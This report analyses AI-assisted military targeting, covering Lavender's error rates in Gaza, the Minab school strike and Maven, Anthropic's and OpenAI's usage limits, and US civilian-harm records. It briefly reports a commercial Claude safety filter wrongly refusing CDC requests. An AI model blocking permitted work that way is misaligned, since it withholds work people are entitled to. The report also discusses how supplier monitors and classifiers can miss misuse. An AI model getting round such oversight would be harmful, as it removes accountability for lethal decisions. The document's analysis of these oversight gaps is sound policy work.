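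Adding the risk of misidentification would barely change the forecast. A 10 percent chance that the target is a civilian raises the estimate from 5 deaths to 5.1. But the expected military gain falls, because the strike has only a 72 percent chance of killing a militant. Sharkey argues for this reason that a target's value should be discounted by the chance that the target isn't there. A limit on civilian deaths alone cannot account for this discount.

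The example treats the two errors as independent, but in practice they can have the same cause. B. told Abraham that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant gave a phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Both checks would then have confirmed the mistake, because the tracking software would have correctly reported that the phone was at home and an officer listening to the call would have heard a male voice.

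### What the 10 percent was measured against

Measuring an error rate requires knowing the correct answers, and the military had little independent evidence of them. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reports that the intelligence unit itself concluded from random sampling that Lavender was 90 percent accurate. The reviewers presumably relied on the same service's files and intercepts that supplied the training data. If those files wrongly listed a man as a Hamas member, Lavender and the reviewer could both misidentify him, and the sample would count this as a correct identification. The 90 percent figure is better understood as the rate at which Lavender agreed with the intelligence service.

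The error rate also depends on what counted as a correct answer. The sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. A source who had worked with the data science team told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Suppose the reviewers judged 270 of 300 names correct, but 30 of those 270 were police officers or rescue workers whom the law treats as civilians. The error rate in that sample would be 10 percent for identifying Hamas affiliates but 20 percent (60 of 300) for identifying lawful targets.

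An earlier Israeli targeting system also had a problem with its examples. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) cites a review of the 2021 Gaza war by a group led by Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America. The system had plenty of data on what analysts had accepted as targets but none on what they had rejected, because the military hadn't kept that data. Misztal hoped the military had since fixed this.

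Checks after each strike could have exposed mistakes that the sample missed. In earlier wars, Israeli intelligence listened to relatives' phone calls to learn whether the target had died and how many civilians had been killed. Sources told +972 Magazine that the army saved time by dropping this check, known as battle damage assessment, for people whom AI had marked as junior militants. The air force told officers whether the building had collapsed, but they often didn't learn whether the target had been inside.

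### Do the numbers help or hurt?

In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI, Jessica Dorsey argues that numerical tools can turn proportionality, a case-by-case judgment, into arithmetic. Suppose two strikes would each probably kill 12 civilians. One would destroy a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, and the other would kill a low-ranking fighter asleep at home. The first may be lawful and the second is much harder to defend, but both fall under a limit of 20 civilian deaths.

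Dorsey worries that a cut-off value meant only to settle who approves a strike also changes how officers think, and that AI will make this worse by producing targets and estimates faster than anyone can deliberate over them. One likely cause is anchoring, the tendency to judge later evidence by the first number one sees. An officer who starts from a limit of 20 may see 12 expected deaths as comfortably low and stop looking for a smaller bomb or a safer time to strike, although the law requires feasible precautions whatever the estimate. Abraham quotes an operations-room officer as saying that under the limit of 20, "In practice, the principle of proportionality did not exist."

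There is still a good case for explicit numbers. Commanders have to make some estimate of civilian deaths, and a written one lets a superior compare officers, spot an outlier or tighten the rule for everyone at once. B. complained that the temporary limit of 5 "made it really difficult for us to attack", because officers couldn't bomb a house when the whole family was home. This is perhaps the best evidence from Gaza that a low numerical limit can restrain strikes. B. also trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

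A Just Security analysis defends statistical estimates with an example from the Second World War, when Allied mathematicians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate that Germany was building 246 a month. The conventional intelligence estimate was 1,400, and German records later showed 245. The analysis argues that statistical estimates of civilian presence might similarly be more accurate than human intelligence in some cases, if militaries combined them with surveillance and corrected them after each strike. But it finds Israel's use of the phone method unlawful, because drones and cameras watched Gaza around the clock and officers could often have looked at a building before bombing it. The IDF would probably answer that such checks were not feasible in the first weeks and that a rough estimate was better than none. That may hold for an urgent strike, but it is a weak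 defence of using the method routinely.

The German records settled the question about the tanks, but Israel had no such records for its civilian casualty estimates. Eleven officers told Kingsley and colleagues that even when the military reviewed a strike, it rarely tried to count the dead civilians. From November 2023, American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was badly inaccurate, and Israeli air force analysts pressed for more drone checks, but this had little effect for several weeks. The London monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, but an outside group can't see the military's forecast for each strike.

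The missing counts also weaken the IDF's defence. It told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from RUSI, a London defence institute, agrees that AI could improve targeting but finds that Israel seems to have used it more for speed than for accuracy. The IDF had forecasts of civilian deaths but, for most strikes, no count of the dead to compare them with. If 200 strikes had an average forecast of 5 civilian deaths and an average count of 12, for example, the military would know that it had to more than double its forecasts or lower its limits.

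## The Minab school strike and the checks on target data

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli air campaign, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while its teachers were trying to send the pupils home. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children. US target records wrongly listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. This was a different kind of error from those in the Israeli estimates in Gaza, which were often wrong about how many people were in a building.

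The missiles seem to have hit their intended target. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded within about a week that the attackers had used highly accurate guided weapons. A UN fact-finding mission later found that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A better casualty forecast would probably not have helped, because when planners believe a building is a barracks, they assume the people inside are military and estimate only the civilian deaths around it.

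### How the school stayed on the target list

The building had once belonged to the naval base. Airwars quotes an NPR review of satellite images, which found that the school was walled off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found coloured walls in images from as early as 2018 and playground markings in images from the months before the strike. It also found an entry in a local business listing and a school website with photographs of the pupils.

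An American analyst noticed the change in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises press reports on the military's inquiry. The analyst recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated MIDB. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

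The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees both databases. The New York Times (2026) reported that the agency had long given Iran's navy less attention than China, North Korea and Iran's missiles. That may help explain why an old entry for a minor naval base remained for so long.

The Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts that prompted users to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" because they wanted target lists ready for the start of the war. Two sources thought this contributed directly to the attack on the school, CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

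Later checks could also have caught the mistake. People normally review each target again in the last day or two before a strike. Commanders can also ask for "target vetting", a check of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether US Central Command, which ran the campaign, did so. Specialists in civilian harm, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, did not assess the site.

The 2019 note was correct, but it never reached the people choosing targets. Linking the two systems might have fixed that. The alerts did reach the people responsible, who went ahead anyway, and better data links would not have changed their decision.

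### What Maven does

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite and drone images, radar data and intelligence reports in one program. Albergotti (2026) describes how staff use it to plan strikes by clicking and dragging, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Maven can suggest targets, help rank them, and compare options by the fuel and munitions they require. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, summarise documents for it. Planning that used to take hours or days can take minutes.

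Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article for the think tank Foreign Policy In Focus. A Pentagon official said Maven had over 100,000 users by September 2026 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026).

This speed makes careful review harder. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Suppose a proper check of one target takes an analyst two hours. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 2,000 hours, or 125 analysts working two eight-hour days. If the military has fewer analysts, it has to start checking earlier, strike fewer targets or check less carefully.

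### The dispute over AI's role

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people rather than AI for the strike. They say the base would have been a "deliberate target", chosen in advance from a list that US staff had built over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. By their account, analysts either missed the changes in the satellite images or noticed them and failed to update the targeting data. If so, more AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search could have found the school.

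A later Bloomberg investigation, summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), attributes a larger role to Maven. People involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. They did not say that the software ordered the attack. The retired general David Petraeus's own assessment is that a person made the final decision.

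Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the Iran war largely worked as programmed. That could be true of Maven at Minab even if Bloomberg's sources are right. A program that passes on a wrong record unchanged has not malfunctioned, but its users may trust the record more because it now appears as a recommendation.

The legal scholar Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, calls this tendency to defer to machines *automation bias*. She cites the Vincennes, whose combat system had marked the Iranian airliner with a fighter jet icon. The crew fired despite data that contradicted the icon. But for Minab she mainly blames the Pentagon, which had given up practices meant to prevent such mistakes. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, similarly told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its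 intelligence.

The old record is the best-supported part of the explanation, because several news organisations reported it from their own sources. The claim that staff trusted Maven too much is plausible, but it rests on anonymous descriptions of one unpublished review. Maven's logs might help settle it if they record how Maven ranked the site and how long anyone looked at the entry. Until someone releases such records, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven *contributed* to these deaths in the sense the hypothetical ten-death rule requires.

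### What officials knew and what they said

- February 28: The military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school's site, a US official later told the Associated Press (2026).
- March 5 to 8: Reuters reported that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. President Trump blamed Iran, saying "that was done by Iran", as quoted in MEAWW's *US missile hit Iranian elementary school due to outdated intelligence*. The investigative group Bellingcat then located video of a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring base. Iran is not believed to have Tomahawks.
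- March 11: The New York Times reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and had used outdated data. Two officials described the same finding in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Pentagon said only that the incident was under investigation.
- April: A general from outside Central Command reportedly submitted a first version of the investigation's report. Central Command kept it.
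- May 19: Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the incident "correlated with a US strike" but did not accept responsibility. He also described the school as "an active IRGC base".
- July: CNN reported the bypassed alerts. Trump called an error by US forces "possible" but doubted that there could be "a conclusive report".
- September 17: The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.
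- October 15: Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publishing their findings until after the November elections.
- November 26: The elections had passed, but the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to O'Connor.

Accounts of the UN report differ on which crime it named. The Associated Press quotes the mission on "indiscriminate attacks", while EconoTimes quotes a finding that the United States had made "a civilian object the object of an attack". A trigger based on harm would require only a finding that the United States caused the deaths, and either of these findings goes well beyond that.

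The military's own battle damage assessment had pointed to the United States within a week. Such assessments have three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen's sources said the military almost always begins the third stage immediately after a notable strike, but nobody had ordered it for Minab by early July.

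A US official told Cohen that the separate investigation replaced the third stage. The two inquiries may well have overlapped, but Cohen's first source said that both could have gone ahead at the same time. Officials also had a reason to avoid a DIA review. In 2025 a third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. It angered the White House, and the DIA's director later lost his job.

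The missing stage mattered because the first two may not reveal this kind of mistake. If a record lists a building as a barracks and the missile destroys it, an assessor who trusts the record will report a success. Central Command also restricted access to interviews with the people involved in the strike, so commanders still choosing targets could not easily learn from them. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, whether a human or a machine made the decision.

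An oversight trigger based on the first damage assessments could have activated within a week of the strike. If the trigger had required the US government to accept responsibility, it would still not have activated almost nine months after the strike.

### Death tolls and missile counts

Airwars collected most of the figures below. Middle East Eye reported the foreign ministry's claims, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) gives the toll of at least 175. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the attack, gives its own figures.

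| Who gave the figure | Date in 2026 | Reported deaths | Missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state broadcaster | February 28 | 40 | – |
| Governor of Minab | February 28 | 51 pupils | – |
| Iranian education ministry | March 1 | 149 pupils | 3 |
| Iranian state media | March | 168 | – |
| Iranian authorities, to The New York Times | March 11 | At least 175 | – |
| Iranian foreign ministry | – | 168 children | 2 |
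| Just Security | – | At least 165 | 3 |
| Prosecutor of Minab county | April 9 | 156 | – |
| UN fact-finding mission | September 17 | 157 | 2 |
| Airwars | October 8 | 157–168 | At least 2 |
| US military | October 8 | None acknowledged | – |

Some reports gave 168 as the total number of deaths, while the foreign ministry gave it as the number of children killed. Cohen cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, 182 people in all. The prosecutor later reduced the total to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. An accurate count may have been hard to reach earlier because about 40 percent of the bodies were at first unidentifiable and many families had to wait for DNA tests.

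The lower figure is more credible partly because Iran's government had no obvious reason to reduce the toll of an attack it blamed on the United States. Airwars also found independent sources for 152 of the 156 names. It later raised its minimum to 157, and its maximum is still 168.

Early descriptions of the victims were also wrong. On March 4 the UN mission said most appeared to be schoolgirls aged 7 to 12 (TimesLIVE, 2026). But boys studied on the ground floor and girls on the floor above, and the prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls.

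These disagreements would not have affected a trigger set at ten civilian deaths. Even the first Iranian figure was four times that threshold, and almost nobody disputes that the people in the school were civilians, although Cooper did make a remark about an active base. It would have been harder to establish whose missile it was. At a threshold of 160, the choice of source would have mattered a great deal.

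The time of the attack is disputed too. The provincial governor put it at 10:45 a.m., according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). An injured teacher put the first missile at about 11:16, and an Iranian news site put it at 11:20. Software that matches reports of harm to the military's log of strikes might require the times to be within 15 minutes of each other. If the missiles hit at 11:20, that software would find no match for a report with the governor's time, and might record that no US strike had caused the deaths.

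### New checks on target data

Central Command has since changed how it checks targets, and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (September 22, 2026) lists the changes. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir modified Maven in dozens of ways so that it can reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building has a military or civilian use. Staff now use more public information about civilian activity near targets and have stricter procedures for updating target records before a strike.

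According to The Decoder, some targeting experts propose automatically comparing targets with data from public services such as Google Maps and sending any discrepancy to a human reviewer.

Most of these reports lead back to Bloomberg. The Yeshiva World and EconoTimes both credit it. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times, but mentions that the DIA was responding to questions from Bloomberg, so the newspaper was probably carrying Bloomberg's article. OHCHR warns casualty recorders about this kind of circular reporting. The 2019 note, the excessive trust in Maven and the September changes may all be real, but the agreement among these websites adds little to Bloomberg's evidence.

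### Would the checks have caught this error?

A map check would take the coordinates and description in a target record and search public maps, directories and websites for schools, clinics and similar places within a set distance. If the record described the target as a naval base but a directory listed a primary school there, the software would flag the target and an analyst would look at recent images.

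This check would probably have flagged the Minab school, which had a website, a directory entry and visible playground markings. But if the map had placed the school 150 metres from its real position, a search within 100 metres could have missed it. A wider search would find more schools but also flag many real military buildings near schools.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets have become civilian buildings. A check flags 8 of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 990, so analysts have 107 flags to examine. At two hours each, this takes 214 hours instead of the 2,000 needed to examine every target. But there are about 12 false alarms for every correct flag, and an officer in a hurry may start to dismiss the flags. The check also misses two civilian buildings, which may now get less attention because they passed.

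Commanders had already dismissed warnings before the Minab strike. A new flag would have given them a more specific warning, since "this may be a school" is harder to ignore than "this intelligence is old". But it would have been certain to stop the strike only if the software had blocked the target until someone resolved the conflict in the data. The Pentagon says that Maven does not remove targets by itself, so the new checks still depend on people to act.

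Maven also cannot correct the military's official databases, a weakness it shares with the analyst's 2019 note. If Maven flags a school and an analyst takes the building off the strike list, the old entry may remain in MIDB for the next planner to find.

A map check would miss other errors. A building that became a shelter last week may not be publicly listed, while a closed school may still be listed and cause a false alarm. Armed forces could list a barracks as a clinic to protect it, and someone who wanted a strike to go ahead could remove a real clinic from a map that accepts public edits. The check also does not show how many civilians are inside a genuine military target.

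Map checks are even less useful when the target is a person. Crootof cites a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten civilians after operators misidentified them. No map could have corrected that mistake. She also cites a review of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, so even perfect identification would not have prevented the rest.

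A simpler rule, a limit on the age of target imagery, could have stopped the Minab strike even if the school had gone unrecognised. The imagery behind the target was seven years old, according to The Decoder's summary of the reporting. Software could block approval of any fixed target that lacks an image from, say, the past three months. This check would only compare two dates, so it would not require a count of the civilians there, and the date of an image is much harder to dispute than a death toll. The rule would delay some legitimate strikes, and it would not help if an analyst glanced at a new image and missed the playground.

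Commanders would want a way around such a rule in an emergency. Arkin's conditions for overriding the robot's weapons ban are personal responsibility and an outside review. The same conditions could apply to old target records, so that a commander who bypassed an alert would have to sign for that particular building.

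## AI companies' limits on military use of their models

The military ran every check that could have spared the Minab school, and its commanders could bypass the alerts. Companies that supply AI models are outside the chain of command and can attach conditions to a sale, but Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude were only promises in a contract. The company could not see whether the Pentagon kept them, and when it refused to drop two of the limits, the government ordered agencies to stop using its products.

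### What the companies' terms forbid

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of Anthropic's military terms and sets out facts that neither side disputed. Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude by training it to follow human values, running filters that can detect and sometimes stop harmful use, and having customers agree to a usage policy. National security agencies use separate models called Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon is looser and permits work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it has always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

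Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained both limits in emails to the Pentagon. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Neither limit concerns how many civilians die, so an officer who used Claude to rank targets and then personally approved a strike on a crowded building would not violate either one.

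OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibited uses, or "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

OpenAI's published contract wording is narrower. It lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes" and bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause does not cover weapons for which no such requirement exists. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes cannot loosen it, but this does not close gaps in the current rules. OpenAI and the Pentagon also added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially purchased data.

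OpenAI relies more on technical controls than Anthropic did. Its models run only in the cloud, and it controls the safety filters, including *classifiers*, programs that sort text by whether it seems to break a rule. OpenAI staff with security clearances are "in the loop", and the company can end the contract if the government violates it. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need to run the model on a device in the field, which the agreement doesn't allow. This argument is good for a drone that must keep working after it loses its connection, but weaker for a weapon that stays connected, because a model in a data centre could choose the target and send the coordinates.

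### What a supplier can see

Suppose an analyst's targeting software sends a model the files on 40 sites and asks for the ten most important. The events that follow leave records in different places:

1. The request, with whatever the files contain, goes into the model's log.
2. The model's answer, a ranking of ten sites, goes into the same log.
3. An officer approves six of the ten. The military's command system records this, and perhaps how long the officer looked at each file.
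4. Aircraft strike five of the six. The military's strike log shows which five.
5. One strike kills a family. Neighbours or a hospital may know within hours, but the military may take weeks to find out, or never look.

Even a supplier with full access to its model's log sees only the requests and answers. Anthropic cannot see either on the Pentagon's systems. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot view prompts, alter the model or shut it down after delivering it. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The California court therefore described the usage limits as "purely contractual".

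OpenAI says its cloud arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. Its statement doesn't specify how much its cleared staff can read. At most, they could examine requests, answers and the volume of use.

A classifier that reads all of this text can still miss important facts. If Claude accurately summarised the outdated record for Minab, a filter comparing the record with the summary would have found nothing wrong.

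The volume of requests isn't much more informative. If a model produces a thousand recommendations in 24 hours, one officer reviewing them all could spend about 86 seconds on each, while 50 officers sharing the work around the clock could spend 72 minutes on each. The supplier would see the same thousand answers in both cases.

In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said, as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026). He still thought Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision "was obeyed here".

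The Next Web objects that someone who doesn't know how the military used the model cannot know whether the military obeyed the principle. This is mostly right. Amodei could reasonably have inferred that it did from the US practice of having people approve targets, but that inference would rest on normal procedure rather than evidence about this strike.

Anthropic can detect more when people use its commercial service. In September 2026 it announced that it had disrupted an Iran-linked account that used Claude to compile "targeting handbooks" on US naval forces, according to Prokerala's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026). The material included ship identifiers and the names of US personnel taken from photo captions, but Anthropic could not tell whether Iran had used any of it in a military operation.

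### The dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits for about two years. In the autumn of 2025, it told the company to remove them all and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Metz reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, that the government refused to accept any restrictions.

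According to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the talks, Anthropic suggested in December that the military could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic probably could not have made a useful decision on such a call, because it would have had only the description given by a caller who wanted permission.

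Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which media reports identified as the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use. Asking contractors was one of the few ways Anthropic could learn what the military did with its model, and the government used the question as evidence against the company.

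On February 24, 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without its limits on military use. If it refused, he threatened to declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems, or to invoke an emergency production law to force it to comply. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

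The Iran campaign began a day later, with Claude in use. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, writes that the Pentagon had built Claude so deeply into its systems that replacing it would take months. Such dependence also makes OpenAI's right to end its contract a weaker safeguard, because a military may need to keep using a model long after the supplier objects.

### Is a supplier's power over its model a security risk?

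Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. One, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. On August 27, 2026, the California court ruled that this wording refers to covert acts, not open insistence on contract terms, and set the designation aside. It also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. The court also noted that, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" about a new contract.

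The second law, from 2018, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Anthropic's exclusion under this law by two votes to one. The news site Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it had no "kill switch", but the court answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on models "trapped in amber".

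The two courts therefore largely agreed that Anthropic cannot access a model already in use but decides how the next one will behave. They disagreed about the government's motive. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI.

The Pentagon's concern has some basis. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A safety filter had flagged the requests by mistake, and a similar refusal in an air defence unit could lead to deaths. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

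However, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before using it, though tests can miss rare or hidden behaviour. The Pentagon could also have bought another company's model, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

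OpenAI's arrangement seems to give it more power over a running system than Anthropic had, because it can update its filters while the Pentagon is using the models. The Pentagon accepted this, which suggests that it objected mainly to Anthropic's insistence on deciding for itself which lawful uses were off limits, rather than to the risk that a supplier might interfere. OpenAI had agreed to "all lawful purposes", and told the government it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

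On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. The exclusion remains in force until the court agrees to rehear the case.

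### Which restrictions could anyone check?

Some restrictions depend on what happened on the battlefield, and others only on what happened inside military computer systems.

| Restriction | Facts needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| No unlawful harm to civilians | Expected harm, the target's military value, precautions taken | Targeting files, intelligence and legal advice for each strike |
| Pause after ten civilian deaths | Who died, who killed them, whether the model contributed | Casualty investigations, strike records and model logs |
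| No firing without human approval | Whether a person approved each attack beforehand | Logs from weapons and command systems |
| No running the model on a weapon | Where the model runs | The supplier's own records, if it runs the model only in its cloud |

"All lawful purposes" is one of the restrictions that a company can check only with facts from the battlefield. To know whether the Pentagon had used a model for an unlawful attack, OpenAI would need most of the evidence a war crimes investigator needs.

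Human approval is much easier to check. Software could match every weapon release to an earlier approval of that target by a named officer. Suppose a military fires 1,000 weapons in a day and the software finds approvals for 997. Someone then has to examine the other three, which could be explained by a wrong clock, a lost record or a weapon that fired without permission. Nobody has to visit a bombed building or decide who was a civilian, and the result could be ready the same day.

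A supplier could not run this check from its model's log, because it would also need the military's firing and approval records, which are highly sensitive. A government inspector from outside the command could examine those records and tell the supplier only whether the military had kept to the term. This would give the supplier no new way to interfere with the model. The command could still add approvals after the fact, so its software would need to send the inspector a digital fingerprint of each record as it was made. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the record's contents, but it no longer matches if someone changes them.

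But approval can mean very little. If a person made the final decision at Minab, as Petraeus believes, the strike complied with this rule. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warns in The Next Web that faster targeting could reduce human approval to a "rubber stamp". A stricter term could require the officer to open the target's file and spend at least ten minutes on it, which could also be checked in a log. However, an officer could leave the file open that long without reading it.

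## The US military's own records of civilian harm

The US military has records that no AI company or outside group can see: strike logs, video, the intelligence behind each target and the forecast of civilian harm. An inspector with access to the logs could confirm that an officer had approved each strike, and software that read all the records could work out roughly where and when most bombs fell. But for most strikes the records contain no count of civilian deaths, because the military usually looks for deaths only after someone reports them.

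The fullest evidence about these records comes from the US-led coalition's war against the Islamic State group (ISIS). The journalist Azmat Khan sued the Pentagon and obtained more than 1,300 of its assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria, covering September 2014 to January 2018. The New York Times published most of them in 2021. In *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), Khan and the Yale law professor Oona Hathaway trace the errors that recur in the assessments.

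### How a report becomes an official casualty

The current procedure comes from a 2023 instruction, which the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) summarises. (The Pentagon has used the name Department of War since September 2025.) It has five steps:

1. A regional command's *civilian harm assessment cell* takes in reports from its own units, the press, social media, aid groups and members of the public. It needs a date, time and place, and some indication that US forces may have caused harm.
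2. The cell, or a unit working with it, looks for US operations near that place and time. If it finds none, it can recommend closing the case.
3. People who had no direct part in the strike review the video, intelligence, planning records and outside reports. They may also interview witnesses.
4. They judge whether US forces "more likely than not" killed or injured a civilian. A commander approves the result, sends it back or orders a fuller investigation.
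5. The Pentagon reports the cases it has accepted to Congress once a year. U.S. Africa Command (2025) also publishes its results every quarter.

"More likely than not" means a probability above one half. Although this standard is reasonable for deciding a single case, adding up the accepted cases is a poor way to estimate total deaths. Suppose 50 reports each allege 4 civilian deaths, and each report has a 40 percent chance of being true. The best estimate is 50 × 4 × 0.4 = 80 deaths, but the military would reject every report and count no deaths. If each report had a 60 percent chance instead, the military would accept them all and count 200 deaths, when the best estimate is 120. So the standard produces an undercount when the evidence for most true reports is weak, as it tends to be when nobody visits the site.

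Under the standard, an assessor who has some reason to believe that US forces harmed civilians, and no stronger reason to doubt it, should accept the report even when evidence is thin. But assessors in the ISIS war often treated missing evidence as a reason to reject reports. Their files predate the 2023 instruction, so they show how the process can fail but not how often it fails now.

### Where reports drop out

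Some reports of civilian harm never reach the review stage. After US forces attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to submit its records of civilian casualties to US Southern Command, but the command had no mechanism for handling them, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

In the war against ISIS, the military accepted a little over 200 of the reports in Khan's files and rejected about 1,100. Hathaway and Khan calculate that about a quarter of the rejected reports lacked basic details, such as a specific location or a 48-hour date range. The military rejected more than half because it could find no record of a strike in the area. These two reasons account for at least about 800 rejections, and most reports never reached a video review.

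Rejecting a report of civilian harm because it matches no logged strike is reasonable only if the strike log is accurate. One assessor warned that the log "is not accurate and shouldn't be used to identify strikes." The coordinates for an April 2016 strike in Mosul were in the west of the city, but the target was a power supply structure at an apartment complex in the east, more than eight kilometres away. For another strike, the military gave Airwars a location it described as accurate to within 100 metres. That location was in a field over 100 kilometres south-east of Raqqa, while the assessment put the target 11 kilometres north of the city.

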